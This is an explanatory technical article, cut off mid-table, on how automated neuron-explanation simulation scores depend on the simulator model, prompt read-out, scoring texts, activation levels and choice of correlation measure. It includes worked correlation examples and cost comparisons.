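# How neuron explanation scores depend on the simulator model and its prompt

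## How a simulation score is computed

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network contains many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number, called its activation, for every token the model processes. In a model like GPT-2, the activation depends on the token and the text before it. Many neurons have activations near zero on most text and higher ones only occasionally. Part of interpretability research is finding out when a neuron's activation rises and describing those cases in words, such as "phrases related to community".

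Researchers used to write and grade neuron explanations by hand, which is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to do both for the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. The grade is called the simulation score. To produce it, a language model reads the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some text, and a correlation coefficient measures how closely the predictions match the true activations. A good explanation should make good predictions possible. But the predictions also depend on the model making them and its prompt, so you can't tell from a low score alone whether the explanation or the predictor is bad.

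Neurons are hard to explain because many of them respond to several unrelated patterns, so much later work uses SAE features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, which it selects for each token from a long list. Each direction is one feature. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation on every token, so the same procedure explains and scores it, and what follows about neurons also applies to features.

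### Explain, simulate, compare

The procedure involves a subject model, an explainer and a simulator. The subject model contains the neurons to be explained. Bills and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). The explainer, which can be a model or a person, writes the explanation. The simulator reads the explanation and predicts activations. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

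The loop starts with the subject model processing a large body of text. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and took, for each neuron, the 20 texts that activated it most. The explainer receives these as lists of tokens, each with its activation. A Chinese-language digest of the paper, *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining large language models"), reproduces a worked example from the prompt OpenAI gave GPT-4. In the text "the sense of togetherness in our town is strong", the activation is 3 on "together", 7 on "ness", 1 on "town" and 0 everywhere else. The example's explanation is that the neuron finds phrases related to community.

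Next, the simulator receives the explanation and a text, without the true activations, and predicts a value between 0 and 10 for every token. There are several procedures, called read-outs, for turning a language model's output into one number per token, and the choice of read-out affects the score. Bills and colleagues say the simulator should ideally interpret an explanation the way an idealized human would. Nothing in the procedure enforces this, and because GPT-4 is used in place of that human, the score also reflects any differences in how GPT-4 interprets the explanation.

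The last step compares the predicted activations with the true ones. OpenAI reported running the whole process on all 307,200 neurons in the model. More than 1,000 neurons received explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI says that explanations scoring at least 0.8 account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour "according to GPT-4".

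### The correlation, worked by hand

The comparison uses the Pearson correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. It equals 1 when one list is a stretched or shifted copy of the other and lies around 0 when the lists have nothing to do with each other. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a single-author preprint, writes out the form that OpenAI's released code uses. Put the tokens of all the scoring texts into one long list and number them from 1 to *N*. Call the true activation on token *i* $x_i$, and the simulator's prediction $y_i$. Then

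$$r=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar x)^2\;\times\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the true and predicted activations over the whole list. The code therefore computes a single correlation over the pooled tokens of all texts, instead of computing one per text and averaging. To check this, Chen recomputed the correlation from GPT-4's stored predictions for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons and matched the published score on every one of them, to within rounding error. (That confirms the formula. It has no bearing on whether GPT-4 simulates well.)

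The formula can be illustrated with an invented example. A neuron has the explanation "phrases related to community", and two simulators use it to predict the neuron's activations on two three-token texts, "Our neighbours gathered" and "Mix together well". Simulator A interprets each phrase as a whole. Simulator B considers each word separately, so it predicts some activation on "Our" and mistakenly predicts activation on "together", even though that text is from a recipe.

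| Token | True activation | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| neighbours | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| gathered | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Mix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| together | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| well | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average* | *1* | *2* | *2* |

Subtracting each column's average from its values turns the true activations into −1, 3, 1, −1, −1, −1, and their squares add up to 14. Simulator A's predictions become −2, 7, 1, −2, −2, −2, and their squares add up to 66. Multiplying the two lists token by token and adding the products gives 2 + 21 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 30. The score is 30 divided by the square root of 14 × 66, which is 0.99.

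Simulator B's predictions become 0, 4, −2, −2, 2 and −2, and their squares add up to 32. Their products with the true list are 0, 12, −2, 2, −2 and 2, which add up to 12, and 12 divided by the square root of 14 × 32 is 0.57. So the same explanation, for the same neuron and the same six tokens, scores 0.99 with one simulator and 0.57 with the other, and someone who saw only the 0.57 might well reject the explanation.

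The true activations in the table run from 0 to 4 and the predictions from 0 to 9, but this mismatch does not affect the score. More generally, Chen states that multiplying all predictions by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. This is convenient because real activations come in arbitrary units, while simulated ones are on a scale of 0 to 10.

A nonlinear change to the predictions, however, can change the score. Squaring all of Simulator A's predictions keeps the tokens in the same order but lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.93. Two simulators can therefore rank the tokens identically and still receive different scores if their predictions are spaced differently.

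The square of the score is the share of the variation in the true activations that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling. For Simulator B this is 0.32, or about a third. Real scores tend to be low. GPT-4's published scores averaged 0.160 over the 400 neurons that Chen sampled, and a score of 0.16 corresponds to less than 3 percent of the variation.

### Which texts the score uses

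The correlation also depends on the texts. Random texts show how the neuron behaves on ordinary language, but Atkinson and Feucht explain that neurons tend to activate rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Suppose a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, with its activity scattered evenly, and the scoring set consists of ten random texts of 64 tokens each. The chance that any of the 640 tokens shows activity is about 6 percent. In the other 94 percent of cases, all true activations are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

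OpenAI used a top-and-random set, which mixes a neuron's most activating texts with randomly drawn ones. The top texts ensure that there is some activity to predict. The random texts lower the score of an explanation so broad that the simulator predicts activity everywhere. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for including the top texts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns may have no short explanation that covers all of its behaviour, but it still seems worth testing the method as if that problem were already solved.

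A top-and-random set contains far more strong activations than ordinary text does, so the score mainly reflects the neuron's behaviour near its peak activation and is not directly comparable with a score from random texts. The mixture also contains cues about where the activity lies that are unrelated to the explanation.

The six-token example also combines a top text, "Our neighbours gathered", with a random one, "Mix together well". On the random text alone, neither simulator has a score, because the true activations are all zero. On the top text alone, Simulator A scores 0.98 and Simulator B scores 0.65. Adding the random text hardly changes A's score but lowers B's to 0.57, because B's worst mistake is in that text. Changing the texts can therefore widen or narrow the gap between two simulators' scores even when the simulators stay the same.

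Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding comparison, ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones while the subject model is running and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. A score of 1 means the predictions do not change, and 0 means the simulated values do no better than the neuron's average activation would. The paper mostly uses correlation because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute and the two scores rise together on average. But a simulation with a very high correlation score can still be a poor substitute for the neuron. According to *大语言模型的解释*, a correlation score of 0.9 went with an average ablation score of only 0.6 on top-and-random texts and 0.3 on random ones.

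### Cheaper scores: detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of computation because it requires a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) added two scores for SAE features, detection and fuzzing, which take less computation and use a model's yes-or-no judgments. In detection, the model reads the explanation and a text and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the model reads the explanation and a text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active.

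In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with the small model GPT-4o mini would cost about \$4,700 by simulation and \$125 by detection or fuzzing. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the methods agree fairly well overall but can still differ considerably on a particular explanation.

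### What the score is a function of

The worked example makes it possible to list everything that goes into the number:

$$\text{score} = S(n,\, e,\, M,\, p,\, D)$$

Here *n* is the neuron, *e* the explanation, *M* the simulator, *p* the prompt together with the read-out, and *D* the set of scoring texts. Published definitions often include fewer variables. *NeuronScope* (2026), which proposes a system for explaining neurons that respond to several things, writes the score of an explanation for a given neuron as Score(*E*, *D*), a function of explanation and data. The simulator appears in the accompanying text but has no symbol. Leaving it out causes no problems as long as everyone uses the same simulator in the same way.

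Papers differ in the simulator and prompt they use. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes a version of the loop with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator, because OpenAI's public interface did not return the GPT-4 token probabilities that the method needed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used Gemini Flash, a Google model, and a prompt that asks for a plain list of numbers. All of these works report a correlation between predicted and true activations, so a reader could easily compare a 0.4 from one with a 0.4 from another. Whether the two scores are comparable depends on how much the simulator model *M* and the prompt *p* affect them.

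Scores may also depend on whether the explainer and simulator are the same model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models, since using one for both roles may make explanations look better than they are. For example, a model might phrase an explanation in a way that it interprets correctly but another reader would misunderstand. OpenAI's original scores may be inflated in this way, because GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator.

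Changing *M* or *p* while keeping *n*, *e* and *D* fixed shows what the simulator contributes. Most comparisons in the following sections do this by varying the read-out, the set of activation levels, the size of the simulator or its fine-tuning. A few change *e* instead, giving the simulator another neuron's explanation to see how much of the score remains, and a few change *D* to remove cues in the scoring texts.

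## Ways of asking the simulator for its predictions

The prompt and read-out, *p* in the formula above, determine what text the simulator receives before it makes a prediction and how its output becomes a number. The code that Bills and colleagues released contains three read-outs: all-at-once, one-at-a-time and written-out simulation. They differ in how much of the text the simulator can use, how much computation they take and what access to the simulator they require. Access often determines the choice of read-out, because companies that sell the use of a model don't always let customers see its token probabilities.

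The mock prompts below reuse the explanation "phrases related to community" and the text "Our neighbours gathered". They are much shorter than the real prompts, and their numbers are invented.

### All-at-once simulation

All-at-once simulation needs one prompt for a whole text. The prompt is few-shot, which means that solved examples come before the real task. It opens with a short instruction, which gives the 0-to-10 scale and adds that most activations will be 0. A few example neurons follow, each with an explanation and a list of tokens and activations. The neuron under test comes last, with the word "unknown" in place of every activation:

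```
Neuron 3
Explanation: words for family members
my           unknown
sister       unknown
and          0
her          0
uncle        9

Neuron 4
Explanation: phrases related to community
Our          unknown
neighbours   unknown
gathered     unknown
```

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at every position of its input in a single forward pass (one run of the network). Ordinary text generation uses only the probabilities at the last position. All-at-once simulation generates no text and instead reads the probability the model assigned to each number at each place where the prompt has "unknown".

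Suppose that after "neighbours" the model gives "unknown" a probability of 90 percent, 7 a probability of 5 percent, 6 a probability of 3 percent and 0 a probability of 2 percent. The code discards "unknown" and anything else that isn't a whole number from 0 to 10, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This gives 0.5 for 7, 0.3 for 6 and 0.2 for 0. The prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities, which is 5.3.

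This works only if the simulator still assigns some probability to numbers in a list full of "unknown". The solved examples help because their lists can switch from "unknown" to real numbers partway through, as the list for neuron 3 does, so a number is a possible continuation on any line.

The probabilities at each position depend only on the input before it. To predict the value for "neighbours", the simulator can use "Our" and "neighbours" but not "gathered". It can't use its earlier predictions either, because the list still has "unknown" beside "Our", so a mistake on one token can't affect the next prediction.

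### One-at-a-time simulation

One-at-a-time simulation gives each token a prompt of its own. The solved examples come first again, this time with all their activations filled in. After them comes a text that stops at the token in question, then the token again on a separate line, and then a request for its activation. The prompt for "neighbours" would end like this:

```
Neuron 5
Explanation: phrases related to community
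Text:
Our neighbours

Last token in the text:
neighbours

Activation of the last token, in context:
```

The model generates a single token in reply. The code takes the 15 most likely candidates for that token, keeps those that are numbers, and averages them as before. As in all-at-once simulation, the simulator can use everything up to and including the token being simulated. But it reads ordinary running text instead of a list with "unknown" on every line, and because the prompt ends where an answer belongs, most of the probability should fall on numbers. A text of 64 tokens requires 64 prompts, each starting with the full set of examples.

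In the released code, the prompt includes, just before the real question, one solved question in the same format. Its text and answer are the same for every neuron, but the code pairs them with the explanation being tested. If that explanation is "phrases related to community", the simulator first gets a demonstration that pairs it with unrelated text and an unrelated activation. This looks like an oversight, and it might make the simulator rely less on the explanation. Nobody seems to have measured the effect.

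### Written-out simulation

Written-out simulation uses no probabilities. The simulator receives the whole text and writes every token out again with a number attached. OpenAI's code has had two versions of this. In the earlier one, the prompt lists the tokens with blanks beside them, and the model copies the list and fills in whole numbers. The later version uses JSON, a standard text format for structured data, because OpenAI found that models copied the tokens more reliably that way:

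```
{"to_find": "phrases related to community",
 "document": "Our neighbours gathered",
 "activations": [
   {"token": "Our",         "activation": null},
   {"token": " neighbours", "activation": null},
   {"token": " gathered",   "activation": null}]}
```

The answer should repeat the list of tokens with a number in place of each "null". The model picks the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time.

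With this read-out, the simulator has the complete text before it predicts anything, so "gathered" can influence the prediction for "neighbours". The numbers it has already written also become part of its input, which could help it treat a phrase consistently, but an early mistake can affect every later prediction. Each prediction is a single written number, so if 0 and 8 are about equally likely, written-out simulation returns whichever is slightly more likely, while all-at-once simulation returns something near 4.

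| | All-at-once | One-at-a-time | Written-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text available for a prediction | Up to the token | Up to the token | Whole text |
| Earlier predictions available | No | No | Yes |
| Prompts for a 64-token text | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| Tokens generated for that text | 0 | 64 | Several hundred |
| Access required | Probabilities inside the prompt | Probabilities for the generated token | Text output only |

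### How the read-outs fail

All-at-once simulation relies on each token staying separate from the tab and the line break around it. A language model splits its input into tokens by fixed rules, and these rules sometimes join neighbouring characters. If the neuron's text contains a line break, the simulator may merge it with the line break at the end of the previous row. The simulator then never receives the token in its original form, and OpenAI's code records a prediction of 0. For most neurons this is harmless. But for a neuron that responds to line breaks, the prediction is 0 on exactly the tokens where the activation is high, so even a perfect explanation would score badly. (A comment in the code warns of similar trouble with tabs.)

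The numbers can also be missing from the results. A provider returns only the most likely candidates for each position, and OpenAI's code requests 15 of them. "Unknown" may take up nearly all of the probability, leaving little for the numbers and every other token in the model's vocabulary, so the numbers may not be among the candidates returned. Chen had this problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download and run. Chen planned to use the 20 most likely candidates, but in a trial on 100 of OpenAI's scoring texts, 21 failed because at least one "unknown" had no number among its 20 candidates. If each text had 64 tokens and the failures were independent, only about one token in 270 had this problem. Chen then used the 100 most likely candidates for the full run, and 88 of 11,590 texts, less than 1 percent, still failed.

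Chen dropped the texts that failed. In the same situation, OpenAI's code has no numbers to average, so it returns 0 for that token and continues without a warning. If a simulator rarely has a number among its 15 most likely candidates, its predictions will therefore contain many zeros unrelated to the explanation.

Written-out simulation fails when the model copies the text incorrectly. The earlier version of the code compares the answer with the original token by token and sets every prediction for the text to zero if any token differs. A model that corrects a typo while copying would fail in this way. The later version checks only that the answer is valid JSON with the right number of entries. If a model skips one token and splits another in two, every number in between ends up on the wrong token, but the code still accepts the answer. A very long text can also make the answer exceed its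 length limit. The answer is then cut off, so it is no longer valid JSON and counts as all zeros.

These zeros don't always lower the score, because zero is the correct prediction for most tokens. Simulator B in the earlier example scored only 0.57, mainly because it wrongly predicted activation on "together" in the recipe text. If B had failed to copy that text, the code would have filled in three correct zeros and the score would have risen to 0.79. If B had instead failed to copy "Our neighbours gathered", the score would have fallen to −0.29. Dropping the failed text, as Chen did, gives 0.65 in the first case. It gives no score in the second, because only the recipe remains and the neuron is inactive throughout it. Formatting errors can therefore raise or lower a score, and the size of the change depends on how the code handles failed texts, which few readers of a score will know.

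### What the read-outs cost

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* estimates the cost of scoring SAE features by simulation. The token counts below are for one feature and 100 texts, and the prices are for 100,000 features.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once simulation | 104,900 | 5 | \$3,600 | \$31,500 |
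| "Token-by-token" simulation | 496,900 | 46,700 | \$18,700 | \$219,100 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | \$676 | \$6,200 |

The token counts in the estimate fit written-out simulation better than one prompt per token, although the name "token-by-token" suggests the latter. If the texts are 32 tokens long, like the examples in that work, 100 texts contain 3,200 tokens. One prompt per token would generate about 3,200 output tokens. The estimate has almost 15 times as many, which is about what it takes to write out each token again in JSON with a number beside it. The input is also only 155 tokens per scored token, which would leave little room for a set of solved examples if each token had its own prompt.

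On this reading, written-out simulation costs five to seven times as much as all-at-once simulation. The table does not include true one-at-a-time simulation, but a rough estimate is possible. All-at-once simulation uses about 1,050 input tokens per text, of which 875 are the same every time and could be stored for reuse. If a one-at-a-time prompt has a fixed part of similar size, a text of 32 tokens needs 32 copies of it, or 28,000 input tokens. That is about 27 times the input of all-at-once simulation, although the difference in cost would be smaller with a provider that charges less for repeated input.

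EleutherAI measured the tokens and time that written-out simulation takes, using a compressed version of Llama-3 70B on a single graphics card. Five texts took about 24,000 input tokens, 1,600 output tokens and 74 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for detection or fuzzing. Some of that time went to a tool that prevents the copying failures above by forcing the model to produce valid JSON. The tool guarantees the format of the answer but doesn't improve the numbers in it.

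Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and features with their explanations, put the price of one score at about 30 US cents, using GPT-4 on 20 texts of 64 tokens each. At that price, scoring one explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would cost about \$92,000. Anyone working at that scale has a strong reason to prefer all-at-once simulation if the model allows it.

### Access to token probabilities

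All-at-once simulation needs probabilities for tokens inside the prompt. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the providers of leading closed models don't offer these, so the table's \$31,500 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a hypothetical price. One-at-a-time simulation needs only the probabilities for one newly generated token, and written-out simulation works with any model that can return text.

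A researcher whose preferred simulator doesn't return its probabilities can change the simulator or change the read-out. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* changed the simulator, using the newly released GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead of GPT-4, and reported good simulation accuracy at a reasonable cost. The later version of OpenAI's code changed the read-out. According to a comment in that version, OpenAI's public interface no longer returns the probabilities that all-at-once simulation needs. The demonstration at the end of the file runs GPT-4o with written-out simulation.

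Either change can affect the scores even when the explanations stay the same. Such changes also make simulators hard to compare fairly. If a study gets predictions all at once from a small open model and as written text from a large closed one, a difference between their scores could come from the model or from the way its predictions were obtained.

Open-weight models avoid the restriction because whoever runs the model can read any of its probabilities. The software can still slow the run. Chen's all-at-once run took 2 hours and 10 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. The card was busy only 4.6 percent of the time on average, because the software spent the rest sorting the 100 most likely candidates for every position. Chen points out that reading the probabilities of the eleven numbers directly would avoid this sorting. It would also ensure that no number is left out.

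### Changing the question and keeping the model

Some of Chen's experiments kept the simulator fixed and changed only its input. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Its prompts have a shared part that contains the explanation and the whole text, with a number in front of each token. Each token then gets its own question, which gives the token's number and repeats the token. Jev returns a probability for each activation level.

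In one test, Chen left the token out of the question, so Jev had to predict the activation on, say, token 17 without the word beside the question. This removed 22 of about 97 input tokens but no information, because the word was still in the numbered text. The mean score over 49 SAE features nevertheless fell by about a third, from 0.497 to 0.335, when Jev had four activation levels to choose from, and 41 of the 49 features scored lower. With two levels, the mean fell similarly, from 0.502 to 0.341.

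The scoring texts in this test were unusual because Chen made them by joining short snippets, most of which had their strongest activation near the middle. A rule that uses only the positions of these middles, without any explanation, scores 0.496 on the texts, so the scores themselves are a poor measure of how well Jev used the explanations. The drop in score between the two versions of the question is more informative, because both versions used the same features, explanations and texts. A plausible cause is that Jev often looked up the wrong token when it was given only a number.

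All three of OpenAI's read-outs avoid this problem because they put each token's text just before the place where its number belongs. Other prompts leave the model to keep track of its position in the text by itself. For example, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* had Gemini Flash return a plain list of numbers. Gemini Flash may be better at keeping track than Jev, but the result is a reason to be wary of low scores from such prompts.

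Chen also tested whether seeing the text after a token improves the simulator's predictions. Written-out simulation shows the simulator this text, while OpenAI's other two read-outs do not. On 100 neurons from GPT-2 XL, Jev scored 0.185 on average with the whole text and 0.182 with only the part up to the token. The difference of 0.0023 is no larger than its standard error, and hiding the later text raised the score about as often as it lowered it. The two sets of predictions had a median correlation of 0.95.

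This makes sense, because a GPT-2 neuron's activation depends only on the token and the text before it, so a simulator that ignored the later text would lose nothing that had influenced the neuron. Later words could still help the simulator apply an explanation such as "the word before a person's name", or recognize a word when the token is only its first half. Such cases were apparently too rare among the 100 neurons, or made too little difference, to change the average. A small average effect doesn't rule out a large one for a particular neuron.

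### Comparing the read-outs with each other

None of this shows how much a score changes when the same simulator uses a different read-out. OpenAI checked its read-outs against human preferences between explanations, but there seems to be no other published comparison of all-at-once and one-at-a-time scores for the same neurons and simulator. Comparisons also seem to be lacking for written-out simulation, even though it is the only one of the three that works with every model.

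The available evidence comes from related experiments. Chen's test with the later text suggests that if written-out scores do differ from the others, the extra text is probably not the main reason. The prompt's layout is a more likely reason. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* tested layouts for the explainer, whose original prompt lists tokens and activations line by line, much as the all-at-once prompt does. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, replacing the list with ordinary text and a short summary of the most active tokens raised the average simulation score from 0.172 to 0.212. With GPT-4 as explainer, both layouts scored 0.174. If simulators behave like explainers, the list would lower a weak simulator's scores more than a strong one's, and one-at-a-time simulation would help the weak one more. This is only a guess, because writing an explanation and applying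 one are different tasks.

The missing experiment would not need much compute, because an open-weight model can run all three read-outs on the same neurons, explanations and texts. Chen's all-at-once run covered 400 neurons and 49 SAE features, with the features tested on two sets of texts, in a little over two hours. One-at-a-time simulation would take longer, but a sample of 100 neurons with ten texts each needs only 64,000 short prompts. Until someone runs the experiment, a difference between two published scores that used different read-outs could be partly or wholly due to the read-outs, and there is no correction to apply.

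## How activations are divided into levels

In all three of OpenAI's read-outs, the simulator predicts activations on a scale from 0 to 10, but real activations are decimals with no fixed upper limit. The solved examples in the prompt show the simulator how the scale works, using true activations of other neurons that OpenAI's code has converted to whole numbers.

### From activations to whole numbers

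For each example neuron, the code finds the highest activation in any of its example texts, $a_{\max}$. It then converts every activation $a$ to a level:

$$\text{level}=\left\lfloor \frac{10\times\max(a,\,0)}{a_{\max}} \right\rfloor$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Here are six activations of an invented neuron whose maximum is 6.0:

| True activation | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
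|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | 0 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 5.17 | 5.83 | 10 |
| Level | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The code first treats all negative values as inactivity, though a GPT-2 neuron can output values down to about −0.17. Rounding then removes small differences, so 3.1 and 3.5 get the same level. Anything below a tenth of the maximum becomes 0, so a single unusually high activation in the examples raises the maximum and reduces more of the neuron's ordinary activity to 0. The levels also omit the absolute scale, so a neuron that peaks at 0.6 and one that peaks at 60 both reach level 10.

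Losing the weak activations probably matters more for writing explanations than for scoring them. The explainer's lists of tokens use the same 0-to-10 scale. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that cause lower activations are also often very different from those that cause the highest ones. If a neuron responds strongly to one kind of text and at less than a tenth of its maximum to another, the explainer receives only zeros for the second kind.

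The direct effect on the score is smaller because the conversion applies only to the prompts. The code compares the simulator's predictions with the original activations, including their decimals and negative values. A simulator that predicted exactly the levels in the table would score 0.994 on those six tokens. Rounding affects the score more where all the activity is weak. On a text where this neuron's activation never rises above 0.5, the correct levels are all 0, and a simulator that predicted them would have no score.

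### Expected values and single answers

Predictions don't have to be whole numbers, because all-at-once and one-at-a-time simulation return a probability-weighted average, called the expected value. If $p_k$ is the probability of the number $k$, the prediction is

$$\hat a=\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_k$$

Suppose the simulator gives 0 a probability of 0.6, 5 a probability of 0.3 and 10 a probability of 0.1. The expected value is 0 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.5. Written-out simulation with the same probabilities would return 0, the most likely number.

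The six tokens from the earlier example show how this affects the correlation. Their true activations are unchanged, and the probabilities are invented.

| Token | True activation | Probabilities | Expected value | Most likely number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our | 0 | 1.0 on 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neighbours | 4 | 0.1 on 0, 0.3 on 5, 0.6 on 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| gathered | 2 | 0.6 on 0, 0.3 on 5, 0.1 on 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
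| Mix | 0 | 1.0 on 0 | 0 | 0 |
| together | 0 | 0.6 on 0, 0.4 on 5 | 2 | 0 |
| well | 0 | 1.0 on 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected values score 0.94 and the most likely numbers score 0.88. The simulator assigns some probability to the neuron responding to "gathered", and averaging keeps this information, which raises the score. Averaging also keeps the probability wrongly assigned to a response to "together", but this lowers the score by a smaller amount.

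Using the most likely number for each token can also score higher than using the expected value. If the neuron's true activation on "gathered" were 0, the most likely numbers would score a perfect 1.00 and the expected values 0.92. The most likely numbers suit a neuron that responds only to one narrow thing, as long as the simulator predicts high activations on the right tokens.

There is a general argument for expected values, though. Group together all tokens on which the simulator has the same information, and let $m$ be the average true activation in each group. Within a group the simulator can't distinguish one token from another, so a prediction $f$ can follow the true activation $a$ only by following $m$. Over a large amount of text,

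$$\operatorname{corr}(a,f)=\operatorname{corr}(m,f)\times\frac{\operatorname{sd}(m)}{\operatorname{sd}(a)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The fraction doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best possible choice of $f$ is $m$ itself or a linear rescaling of it. If the simulator's probabilities are accurate, its expected value is such a choice, apart from the small errors due to rounding. The argument fails if the probabilities are wrong. For example, a simulator that gives activity a probability of 0.2 on every second token, with no good reason, would do better to answer 0 on those tokens.

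Single answers also work poorly with vague explanations. Since most activations are 0, a simulator given a vague explanation may assign 0 the highest probability on every token, even if it correctly gives some tokens a higher chance of activity than others. The single answers are then all 0, so no score can be calculated, but the expected values still differ between tokens.

### Rescalings that leave the score unchanged

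Pearson correlation is unaffected by linear rescaling, so a set of levels can run from 0 to 10, from 0 to 1 or from 50 to 60 without changing the score. Chen relied on this when running Jev, which accepts at most ten options, on a scale of 0 to 9. Having ten levels instead of eleven could still affect the score, because it changes the options Jev chooses from.

OpenAI's calibration step fits a straight line that converts simulated activations into the neuron's own units. For example, a line through zero with a slope of one half converts predictions of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 0.5 and 1. Ablation scoring needs this conversion because it inserts the simulated values into the running model. Chen points out that calibration doesn't change the correlation score as long as the fitted slope is positive.

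A negative slope reverses the sign of the score. An ordinary least-squares line has a negative slope exactly when the predictions correlate negatively with the true activations. Fitting such a line and scoring its output on the same data would therefore turn a score of −0.1 into 0.1, making a misleading explanation look slightly useful.

Other measures do depend on the scale. OpenAI's code can also store a score based on the absolute differences between true and predicted activations:

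$$1-\frac{\text{mean of }|a-\hat a|}{\text{mean of }|a|}$$

For the expected values in the table above, the differences and the true activations each add up to 6, so this score is 0. Halving every prediction reduces the sum of the differences to 2 and raises the score to 0.67, while the correlation stays at 0.94. With a measure like this, a simulator could score badly just because its predictions were too high throughout, even if it had the pattern right.

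Pearson correlation is convenient, and some evidence also supports using it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran 18 metrics through two sanity checks, one with missing labels and one with extra labels, to test whether each metric can detect a description that covers too little or too much. Pearson correlation was one of five metrics that passed both.

### Curved rescalings and rank correlation

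Nonlinear rescalings, such as squaring Simulator A's predictions in the earlier example, can change the score. In a smaller example from Chen, the values 0, 1 and 2 have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.961 with their squares.

Equal steps between a simulator's levels may not correspond to equal steps in activation. For example, the simulator might predict 8 for any token that fits the explanation well, and 9 or 10 only in rare cases where the neuron's activation is twice as high. Its predictions would then be in the right order but wrongly spaced, which linear calibration could not correct.

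Spearman correlation avoids the problem because it replaces each value with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order. For example, the values 0, 1 and 2 have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1 with their squares.

The drawback of Spearman correlation is that it counts every rank equally, including those of tokens on which the neuron is practically inactive. For example, a GPT-2 neuron might be clearly active on ten of its 640 scoring tokens, with activations on the other 630 that are close to zero but all slightly different. If a simulator ranks the ten active tokens perfectly and predicts 0 for the rest, its Pearson correlation can be close to 1, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.21 because it has failed to rank 630 tokens whose order hardly matters. If its predictions for those 630 tokens vary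 slightly at random instead, the Spearman correlation falls to about 0.05.

SAE features behave differently because most of their activations are exactly 0. With 630 true zeros and 630 predicted zeros, the tied tokens rank equally in both lists, so the Spearman correlation is 1. Spearman correlation can therefore make neurons look much harder to explain than features, even when the simulator does equally well on the tokens that matter.

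The choice of correlation measure can also change which simulator scores higher. Chen gave Jev the same explanations and texts that GPT-4 had used for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. With ten levels, Jev had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.197, compared with GPT-4's 0.160, and scored higher on 256 of the neurons. The mean Spearman correlations were 0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance.

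The two measures disagreed more clearly with four levels. Jev was ahead on 251 of the 400 neurons by Pearson correlation, but GPT-4 was ahead on 225 by Spearman correlation. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the Spearman one only 1.4 percent of the time. Both results can hold because Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few tokens with high activations, while Spearman correlation depends mostly on the order of the many tokens with low ones. People usually want an explanation to identify when a neuron is strongly active, so Pearson correlation seems the better choice here, despite its sensitivity to spacing.

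### Two, four or ten levels

OpenAI's eleven levels are a convention, and a simulator could also choose between fewer. Chen tested this with Jev, whose options can include descriptions. The two-level version offers "not the described thing" and "the described thing". The four-level version adds an option for weak or indirect relations and one for the strongest possible instance. The ten-level version runs from "nothing to do with the description" through steps such as "a mild connection" to the strongest possible instance. Another ten-level version uses bare numerals as options, and a legend elsewhere in the prompt defines them.

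| Version | Input tokens per question | Mean score, 49 SAE features | Mean score, 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 described levels | 69 | 0.502 | 0.179 |
| 4 described levels | 97 | 0.497 | 0.191 |
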